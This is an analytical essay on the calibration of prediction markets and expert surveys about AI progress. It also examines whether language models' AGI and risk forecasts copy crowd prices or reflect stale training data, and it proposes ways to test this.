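The best argument for trusting these sites is their record on resolved questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) compared prices with outcomes across Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, excluding those that lasted under a week or had fewer than three traders. It used each market's price three days after opening, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved. On average, prices overstated the chance of yes by about 8 percentage points at the early reading, 6 at the midpoint, and 1 near the end.

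The study also measured how much the prices improved on the base rate. Its skill score is 1 − *B*/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *B* is the market's Brier score and *b* is the share of markets that resolved yes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the base rate every time.

| Manifold topic | Markets | Early skill | Midpoint skill | Late skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
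| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

About 32% of the AI markets resolved yes, so someone who always answered 32% would have had a Brier score of 0.217. The skill scores imply Brier scores of about 0.181 for early prices and 0.079 for late ones. Prices on AI markets were therefore more accurate than the base rate, but most of the improvement came near the end. For markets that took a year to resolve, prices a few days after opening were barely more accurate than the base rate.

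These numbers are provisional. A commenter pointed out that the filters use facts nobody had when the early prices were set, such as how many people would eventually trade and when the market would resolve. The author agreed and said he would withdraw the post while he looked for a fix. The overall bias towards yes may also have little to do with AI. More than 6,000 of the markets were about New Year's resolutions for 2024, and only 16% of those markets resolved yes.

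We could learn little about the accuracy of AGI forecasts from even a perfect study of this kind. Its late prices look accurate partly because someone picked them afterwards, knowing when each market ended. A person reading an AGI forecast in 2026 can't tell whether the question is near its end or has barely started. The sample also leaves out unresolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against. When one does resolve, that single outcome won't be enough to distinguish a well-calibrated 60% from an overconfident 90%.

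Forecasts of nearer AI milestones offer some indirect evidence about AGI dates, and most of them have lately underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from a panel he belongs to. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

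AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true and the other four were too optimistic. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd scored panels of experts and superforecasters, whose errors are a better guide to a crowd's. Those errors suggest that a crowd's AGI date is more likely to be too late than too early, at least if AGI is defined by test scores. This may not hold for definitions that require AI to transform the economy, because Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

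### Whose consensus the pages record

The Metaculus crowd expects AGI much sooner than most surveyed groups of experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and found median dates of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The Metaculus forecast was about 2032 a few weeks before that survey.

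| Group | Year asked | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2026 | 50% by April 2030 | Four tests, including robotics |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 25% by about 2048 | Same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 2023 | 28% by 2030 | Same as Metaculus |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people |
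| AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2116 | The same for every occupation |
| AI experts | 2026 | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work |

The 2026 panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that would probably be lost in a short quotation. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's definition also differs from Metaculus'. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This doesn't require a robot, but it is otherwise a far higher bar than a set of exam questions. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

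Surveys of researchers show how much wording can matter. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when AI could do "every task" was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The gap with superforecasters also depends on when people answered. The 33 superforecasters in the table used Metaculus' definition, and their forecast looks decades later than the crowd's current one. But they answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Metaculus' median was mid-2057 at some point that year. Samotsvety's forecasters, who know more about AI and answered a year later, were much closer to Metaculus' current forecast. Timing and interest in AI may explain as much of the disagreement as forecasting skill does.

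Someone who finds "experts expect AGI by 2030" in a corpus should check who the experts are. If the source is a forecasting page, they are volunteers with an interest in AI who answered a question about four specific tests. Pages that report surveys of researchers give dates a decade or more later, and often also use the term AGI.

### A stale forecast about the Olympiad

In an undated comment, apparently from mid-2024, Pfau cited a market that gave "general LLMs" a 44% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026. He took this as a sign that mathematical ability would come from general language models as well as specialised maths systems, and so would carry over to other work.

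The event happened in July 2025, five months before the deadline, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger records as gold-medal standard. It is unclear how the market itself resolved, because the text of Pfau's comment doesn't include the market's title or rules. The rules could have affected the result, since a related Manifold question that required a publicly accessible model resolved no.

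By September 2026, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, which made the forecast even more out of date. A model that learned the 44% forecast as current would treat a settled event as slightly less likely than not and badly underestimate what AI can do in mathematics.

This doesn't make 44% a bad forecast for its time. Its Brier score was 0.31, a little worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored, but events with a 44% chance should happen fairly often. A reader also can't tell from the number when the comment was written, because the related Manifold market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, just before the contest and about a year after Pfau wrote.

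## Testing whether model forecasts copy earlier crowd prices

Researchers often test language models on questions from forecasting sites and compare the models' answers with the crowd's. Paleka and colleagues argue that this comparison can be circular, because a model may match the crowd simply by repeating crowd forecasts from its training data or search results. They call this piggybacking on human forecasts.

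Piggybacking can also distort comparisons between models. Two models with similar cutoffs may have trained on different forecasting pages, and the one that trained on more of them could score better without being a better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues are particularly worried about ForecastBench, a benchmark that treats the crowd's forecast as the right answer on unresolved questions. A system that looks up the market and repeats its price would match that standard without doing any forecasting. (Prices in the prompt have a similar effect: according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), repeating the price that ForecastBench supplies already earns a high score.)

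One proposed fix for this copying is to score models on how much they improve on the crowd's forecast. A model that only copied the crowd would then score zero, and testers could even show every model the past prices. Human forecasters can also see the crowd's forecast, but they have an incentive to beat it.

Paleka and colleagues say, however, that they have no proof that the problems they list inflated any published result.

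### Comparing models with the price at their cutoff

The best indirect evidence on copying comes from Douven, who tested 15 models on 208 yes-or-no questions from Manifold. Each question had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Douven treated the first day of each model's stated cutoff month as its cutoff and looked up each question's price after the last bet before that date. He then computed Brier scores for the model's forecasts and for those prices. If the models were repeating recent prices, the two scores should be close.

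| Model | Cutoff | Model's Brier score | Cutoff price's Brier score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 |
| Phi-4 14B | June 2024 | 0.381 | 0.221 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek-chat | November 2024 | 0.361 | 0.165 | 2.19 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 0.286 | 0.142 | 2.01 |
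| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |

The 15 models' Brier scores ranged from 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's, averaging 1.95 times. When Douven averaged the models' forecasts on each question, the combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, about twice the market's score in August 2025.

All 15 models scored worse than 0.25, the score someone would have gotten by answering 50% to every question. The questions were almost evenly split, with 107 resolving yes and 101 resolving no.

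### What the gap rules out

A model that had memorized every cutoff price and repeated it as its forecast would have scored about as well as the market. None of the models scored close to that, so it's unlikely that they were generally copying cutoff prices.

The scores leave room for copying on a minority of questions. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the price on half of them. To end up at 0.273 overall, it would have needed to score about 0.41 on the other half, which is as bad as Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the study. If it copied on only a fifth of the questions, it would have needed about 0.31 on the rest, which is ordinary for these models. (Both calculations assume that the copied questions were no easier or harder than the others.)

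A remembered price could also move every forecast part of the way toward it. Suppose a model would answer 30% on its own, the market is at 80%, and the remembered price moves the model's forecast a fifth of the way, to 40%. If the event happens, the market's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.04. The model's is 0.36, compared with 0.49 if it hadn't remembered the price. The model's score is nine times the market's, even though the price moved its forecast by ten points.

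Another possibility is that the models copied prices from long before their cutoffs. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several open models predicted the text of monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. The RedPajama models had trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from around 2019. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. A model with a cutoff in August 2025 might therefore have trained mostly on a market's price from a year or more earlier.

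Copying old prices doesn't explain Douven's result. Even the March 2023 prices scored 0.230, better than any of the 15 models. A model that copied prices from any cutoff date in the study should have done better than these models did.

Some of the early prices weren't set by trading, which weakens that argument a little. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about 26% of the markets had no bets before the cutoff, and many of those markets may not have existed yet. Douven used the creator's opening price for them instead. At the August 2025 cutoff, he did this for only 13 markets, or 6.3%. When he excluded these markets and some others whose prices hadn't moved, the ratios ranged from 1.40 to 2.68, averaging 1.94, so the market's advantage doesn't depend on them.

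The later cutoffs have a different problem because many of the questions had already resolved by then. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved, so the training data could have included the outcomes as well as the prices. Remembered outcomes would improve a model's score and shrink the gap, so they can't explain the gap. Sonnet was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff, compared with 44% of those that resolved later. If it often failed to recall whether an event had happened, it probably didn't recall the earlier odds either.

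Douven's prompting may also have hidden some copying. He used a single prompt and turned each title into a statement, so a question asking whether the US government would shut down on a certain day became a claim that it would. A model might recall a page's price from the original title but not from a reworded one.

Most importantly, Douven reported how accurate the models were but not how closely their answers followed the cutoff prices. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It replays settled Polymarket questions as of a past date, then scores each forecast against the outcome and the market's price on that date. Douven has published his data, so someone could measure how closely the answers followed the prices with little extra work.

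Finally, we can infer little about the most famous questions from an average over 208 questions, and perhaps little about newer models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in larger models of the same family.

### Whether models can remember a price

To copy a price from training, a model has to remember it, and models remember some published numbers very well. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training cutoffs. *Total Recall* (2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that the model it tested recalled economic data impressively accurately but tended to blend figures from different periods. The model was also likely to treat some figures as available before their release.

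Models seem to remember the events behind prediction markets less exactly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models about 100 past events from Kalshi. In one case, a model named the right number-one song but got the timing details wrong. Models often misremembered events in politics, climate and weather.

A market price should be harder for a model to memorize than a growth figure or an election result, because the price changes constantly and few pages repeat any one value, while thousands may repeat the figure or result. Metaculus' AGI dates are probably among the easier forecasts to memorize, because news stories, blogs and reference sites quote them. If models copy crowd forecasts at all, they are more likely to do so on a question like that than on a typical Manifold market.

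### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If crowd forecasts affect a model's answers, a developer could try telling the model to ignore them. There seems to be no published test of this for forecasts remembered from training, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction to ignore later events.

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the earlier questions, as one would expect if they remembered some outcomes. Li and colleagues then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed 48% of the gap.

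Metaculus forecasters found the later questions about as hard as the earlier ones. Their Brier scores in the first two weeks of each question were 0.232 for the earlier group and 0.243 for the later one.

A comparison of two models with different training cutoffs supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.1's cutoff is September 2024, while the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek's. On those questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late 2024 questions therefore probably came from training on text about their outcomes.

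The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models didn't mention events after the date in the instruction. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067. Metaculus may therefore influence a model's answer even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

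The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. By the same logic, a widely quoted AGI date would be harder to suppress than the price of an obscure market.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found much less sign of remembered outcomes. Its four Claude models did worse on Polymarket questions from before their cutoffs than on later ones, though by at most about 0.03. The questions were sampled from more than 600,000 markets, most of which probably got little press. Prominence mattered in this study too. The models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on obscure ones before the cutoff, but worse on the heavily traded ones after it. The study didn't compare the models' forecasts with crowd prices, so it can't show whether the models copied them.

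Better prompts help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions to forget everything after a given date and found them promising but limited. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on those instructions by having the model first restate its cutoff, then list relevant facts with their dates. The hardest questions were about the consequences of a later event that the questions didn't mention, and the model had to answer as if that event hadn't happened. On these, the new prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while telling it to think step by step instead cut the rate to 25.1%. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o failed on about a third of them. These questions are probably the closest comparison to remembered crowd forecasts, which would also affect answers indirectly.

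These studies are about outcomes, and an instruction to ignore crowd forecasts might work better or worse. Prices probably leave a weaker trace than outcomes, so there may be less to suppress. But a model may also be unable to distinguish between what it learned from forecasting pages and what it learned elsewhere.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for its AGI forecast with and without the instruction, and the two forecasts differ by 5 percentage points. If the instruction removed only 48% of the crowd's influence, the full influence would be about 10 points. We don't know whether Li and colleagues' 48% figure applies to crowd forecasts, but the 5 points are probably not the whole effect.

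### Why agreement is not copying

A model's forecasts could closely match the market's without being copied from it. When a company announces a delay, traders sell and the price falls. A model trained on news stories about the delay may also lower its forecast, even if it never trained on the market's page. Traders and models learn from many of the same sources, so we should expect their forecasts to be somewhat similar.

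*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) shows how shared information can look like influence. Spiro looked for copying in the other direction, testing whether Metaculus forecasters moved towards language models' answers after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions open before and after the launch, the crowd tended to move towards the forecasts that models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd was also moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining link was small enough to be chance.

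Spiro also found that the models' average bias across five subjects correlated with the crowd's bias before ChatGPT (r = 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but a correlation across five subjects is weak evidence (p = 0.053), and the crowd's technology figure comes from only 16 questions. Even if the models did inherit these biases, the source could as easily have been newspapers as Metaculus.

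Different models also give similar forecasts. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Two models that always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. So if three models gave the same AGI date, that would be weak evidence that all three had copied it from one page.

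Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four frontier models about open Polymarket questions without showing them the prices. They also tested how well each model remembered the outcomes of the ten most similar past markets. Models that remembered those markets better gave forecasts closer to the current price, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for copying. The difference between remembering none of the ten and remembering all of them perfectly was about 4.5 percentage points.

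This could happen because the models trained on more forecasting pages about those subjects. It could also happen because they trained on more news about them, which would make their forecasts better informed and so closer to the market's. Bhaskara and colleagues say they can't rule out shared causes such as training data coverage.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) provides some evidence that systems built on language models do not simply copy market prices. It combined one system's forecasts with prices from heavily traded markets, and the most accurate mix gave the system about a third of the weight. A system that only repeated the market's price would not have made the mix more accurate. But a forecast can be partly copied and still contain new information.

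The same difficulty applies to AGI dates. Between February and October 2025, the Metaculus date for general AI moved about three years later. If a model with an October 2025 cutoff gave a date three years later than its predecessor did, it could have copied Metaculus, but it could also have learned from other forecasters who moved their dates, or from the news they were reacting to.

### A test using a price that moved

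To tell whether a model is copying the crowd's price or responding to the same news, a researcher could compare two models with different training cutoffs. The test would use questions whose price moved a lot between the cutoffs, and similar questions that no forecasting site ever listed. News can affect a model's answers to both sets, but only the listed questions have a price to copy.

Suppose a market stood at 30% at model A's training cutoff and 60% at model B's, six months later. The models should come from the same developer and be as similar as possible apart from their cutoffs. The researcher turns search off, asks both models the listed question and a matched one, and repeats this for many question pairs. The numbers below are invented averages.

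| | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd price on listed questions | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| Models' answers, listed questions | 35% | 50% | +15 |
| Models' answers, unlisted questions | 34% | 45% | +11 |

The price might explain 4 points of the 15-point rise in the models' answers to the listed questions. Their answers also rose by 11 points on questions with no price, presumably because of six more months of news. Without that comparison, the models would appear to have followed the price halfway.

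To measure this pull, let *w* be the weight of the remembered price in a model's answer, with the remaining weight on the forecast it would have made anyway. On listed questions, the answer should change by *w* × 30 + (1 − *w*) × 11. Setting this equal to 15 gives *w* = 4/19, or about 21%. If the models had copied the prices exactly, their answers would have risen by 30 points, and *w* would be 100%.

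In the same calculation, if the news alone would have moved the models' forecasts by 30 points, forecasts on the listed and unlisted questions would change by the same amount whether or not the models copied. The best questions are therefore those whose price moved without news, for instance because one large trader bought heavily or the question's creator clarified the rules. If the rules were clarified, the researcher has to leave the clarification out of the prompt, or the models could respond to it directly.

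Difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics, compares changes in two groups. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this method to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict it.

The hardest part is finding good matches. Forecasting sites tend to list questions that people find interesting, so unlisted questions may get less news coverage. One solution is to give a third model, with a training cutoff before both dates, archived news from each date with any odds removed. The researcher then keeps only the question pairs on which its forecasts move by similar amounts. Ye and colleagues built an archive that could help. It contains about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and their software shows a model only those written before a chosen date.

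Several other choices would make the result easier to trust:

- The price should have stayed near 30% for months before A's cutoff and near 60% for months before B's, so that it matters less which day's copy was in the training data.
- All the questions should still be unresolved at B's cutoff, so that neither model can know the outcome.
- The researcher should test the cutoffs instead of relying on the official dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this by asking models about events from different months and finding where their answers get worse.
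- An older model with a cutoff before the listed questions opened should show no difference between the two sets. If it does, the matching is faulty.

The test would need about 200 pairs of questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average extra change of 4 points on listed questions, assuming that change varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. A study like this can easily include too few questions. Spiro's 179 gave only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough, but the paper's own standard error implies about 1,300.

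A positive result still wouldn't prove that the price itself was responsible. The question's page also contains background, comments and rules, and a good argument in the comments could move a model's answer in the same direction as the price. Comparing models trained with and without the pages, or with altered prices, would be a more direct test.

Testing what a model remembers could help show whether its forecasts copy earlier crowd prices. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked a Llama model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, with "unknown" as a third option and no news in the prompt. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares more than tripled at one point, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Its forecasts from news headlines were better for companies and dates it seemed to remember, but this link disappeared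 after its training cutoff. Researchers could ask a model for a prediction market's past price in the same way. If the model is copying, past prices should influence its forecasts most where it can recall them.

A model's wrong memories of a price may be even more useful for detecting copying. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) argues that forecasts based on memory would repeat the memory's errors, and found no sign of this in its own forecasts. Suppose a market was at 60% when a model's training data ended, but the model answers 45% when asked for that price. If its forecast also leans towards 45%, the news is a less likely explanation for the forecast. However, the model might have no memory of the price and be giving its own forecast instead. The evidence for copying would be stronger if an archived copy of the page showed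 that the price had been 45% at some earlier time.

This last check could work on a single famous question, such as Metaculus' date for general AI, where collecting 200 matched pairs is impossible. Archived copies of that question show several different dates. A researcher could test which date a model recalls, and whether the model's own forecast is closer to that date than to the earlier and later ones.

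## Measuring what models expect of AI and how dated it is

Language models tested in 2026 mostly predicted AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and put the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 10%. The risk figure comes from a careful study of 241 models, while the AGI dates come mainly from informal polls. Many of the answers seem to be based on outdated information about the world.

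### Estimates of catastrophic risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked language models for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Kauk took the question word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked each model five times, with no web access, and averaged the answers.

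| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did. Averaging explains a little of this, but Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers would have had a standard deviation of only about 6 points, a quarter of the researchers'.

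Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. Estimates did rise with a model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best estimate, though it raised the top of the range the model gave.

Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments and thinks they probably reflect the training data, including published surveys, and developers' choices in post-training. In 18% of answers, the explanation contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters". That percentage is weak evidence of how often the models relied on such sources, because a model can mention researchers without using their numbers, or use a number without mentioning its source.

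Models' estimates also vary with the wording of the question. The AI software company Opper publishes polls in which several models answer a user's question. In one, five models chose from a set of ranges for the chance that superintelligent AI will cause extinction or leave humans in the position of pet cats. Three chose 26–50%, two chose 1–10%, and none chose the range in between. In a larger poll, Opper asked 50 models to reason for themselves instead of "parroting" someone else's estimate, and summarized the answers as 10% to 20%.

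A single conversation can mislead even more. In *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a user reports that Claude gave that estimate near the end of a long exchange. When the user started a new session from the published part of the exchange, Claude wouldn't give a number.

### Dates for AGI

Opper's 2026 poll of 50 models is the broadest recent source on when models expect AGI. Its question defines AGI as AI that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, match professionals' knowledge across fields, and program and control robots at least as well as people. Metaculus' question on general AI is similar, but its robotics requirement, assembling a model car, is easier to meet.

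Opper's summary puts AGI in 2038 and reports that 47 of the 50 models agreed, but the individual answers range from 2031 for Grok 4.20 to 2075 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Older models mostly gave dates between 2045 and 2075, and many newer ones gave dates between 2032 and 2042.

We can compare some of these answers with the date the crowd was predicting when each model's training data ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cutoffs for the first two models below, and *LLMLagBench* gives the other two.

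| Model | Training data ends | Model's AGI date | Metaculus date around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 2045–2055 | October 2031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 2052 | October 2031 |
| Grok 3 | December 2024 | 2045 | April 2030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 2034 | April 2030 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave dates about two decades later than Metaculus did, so they weren't repeating the latest crowd forecast. Their dates are closer to the AI researchers' 2023 median of 2047, which Sarma and colleagues note was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. But the models' dates are also close to Metaculus' 2022 date of mid-2057, so a model trained mostly on old copies of that page might have given them.

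Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 have training cutoffs about a month apart, yet the dates they gave differ by 11 years. With only one answer from each model, the gap could be due to chance or to differences in their training.

The answer options matter as well, as four other Opper polls show for one model, Claude Opus 4.6:

- In Opper's debate among four models, all of them settled on 2029–2032.
- In a poll of five models, Opper counted it among the four that expected AGI after 2030.
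- In a debate over single years, Opper recorded it arguing for 2030.
- When the choices were 10, 50 or 100-plus years, it told Opper that AGI within 10 years "feels overconfident" and chose 50.

The definitions in these polls may have differed, and in the debates the models could read each other's arguments. Still, a model that expects AGI by 2032 shouldn't consider a 10-year forecast overconfident. A belief here has to survive rewording, so these answers don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 had a belief about when AGI will arrive.

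Models that can search the web need separate treatment. In the 50-model poll, the search-connected model Sonar Pro quoted two Metaculus dates, 19 November 2027 for weakly general AI and August 2033 for the stronger kind, and gave 2028 and 2033 as its own estimates. In another debate, Opper recorded the same model choosing "10–20 years" and citing the AI critic Gary Marcus. The model probably copied its first answer from that day's search results, so that answer is not evidence of what it learned in training.

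The same problem affects a December 2025 exercise described in AI Digest's *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (2025). Agents with web access put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40% to 60%. The organizers had suggested that the agents form their own views before reading other people's, but one agent collected published risk estimates from more than 20 forecasters.

Opper asked six later models for the chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Five gave about 10%, and Claude Opus 5 gave 4–6%. GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its initial estimate after reading Claude's argument, so the six forecasts weren't independent.

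### The 2024 study and the experts

The earliest study of this kind seems to be *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, December 2024), which asked 16 leading models from mid-2024 for the chance of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5% in the abstract and 12.25% in the paper's table. The abstract attributes the highest forecast to GPT-4o, but the table attributes it to pplx-70b-online and lists GPT-4o at 45%. The word "online" in pplx-70b-online suggests that this model could search the web.

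The prompt probably had a large effect on these numbers. It gave the models a base rate of 1%, and most of them described their method as updating from that rate. The prompt also listed three unusual conditions for AGI: an AI wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, discovers a cancer treatment with colleagues who don't know it is an AI, and runs a multinational company for a year at record profit.

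Davide and colleagues write that the models' forecasts for 2030 "closely align" with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave a 10% chance by 2027. But 2027 is three years earlier. The survey also gave a 50% chance by 2047, and linear interpolation between the two gives 16% by 2030. These figures are for AI that can do every task. For AI that can do every occupation, the survey gave a 10% chance by 2037, so its forecast for 2030 was below 10%. The models' median falls between the survey's two forecasts for 2030, and neither of the survey's definitions is much like the one in the prompt.

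The agreement is therefore mostly a coincidence of round numbers. Davide and colleagues concede later in the paper that using the survey to judge the models' performance "would not even be appropriate", because the models and the experts received different instructions.

### Why the answers may be out of date

Nobody can yet check a model's predicted date for AGI, but Wu and colleagues tested six models' predictions for 4,760 scientific results, about a quarter of them in AI. They asked each model in which month each result would become public. For results published after their training cutoffs, all six tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Those two models' cutoffs are only two months apart, so the age of their training data can't fully explain the errors.

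Wu and colleagues' choice of results also exaggerates how late the models' predictions are. Every result had appeared by March 2026, within seven months of GPT-5.4's August 2025 cutoff, so that model could guess a date years too late but only months too early. One forward-looking question avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

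One likely reason for late answers is that training text is weighted towards the past. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases such as "In 2010" in the pretraining data of OLMo2, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. A corpus like this probably also contains more text from the years when people expected AGI around mid-century than from the months just before the cutoff.

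A model's knowledge of recent events can also be thinner than its official cutoff suggests. *LLMLagBench* tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. GPT-OSS-120B's answers got much worse for events after September 2023, although its developer stated a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

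Models can also be wrong about today's date. Grok 3 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2024, but in the 50-model poll it described its forecast as based on trends "as of 2023". Claude Haiku 4.5 put weak AGI in 2030 and described this as 6–8 years away, which implies a current date of 2022–2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that AGI would arrive in 2029 after a "5-year sprint from today's models", which would make the current year 2024.

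These two kinds of staleness can shift a forecast in opposite directions. A model that doesn't know about recent progress will probably expect AGI too late. But a model that expects AGI in five years, and counts from 2024 when it is 2026, will give a date two years earlier than it should. We therefore can't correct a stale forecast by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

Stating the date in the prompt may not fully fix this either. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's sense of the current year in two ways. They asked the model for the year, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there" to find the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the second measure differed from the training cutoff by an average of 10 months.

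They then put a sentence such as "The current year is 2041" in the instructions of a small OLMo2 model trained to use such sentences, and repeated this for 351 years. When asked the year, the model gave the one in its instructions 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models did better, but the best matched only 53.3% of the time.

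Choosing a verb is very different from forecasting AGI, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model's predicted dates for AGI resist correction in the same way. But the result shows that a model can give the right date when asked and still produce text that fits an earlier year.

### A protocol for measuring a model's forecast

A tester who wants to know what a model expects, and how dated it is, could do the following with search turned off:

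- **Fix the definition.** Put the full definition of AGI in the prompt, and choose one that people have also answered, such as Metaculus' rules or the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.
- **Ask for probabilities by fixed dates.** Use a separate conversation for each deadline. In some of them, ask for the chance that AGI has *not* arrived, to check that the answers add up to about 100%.
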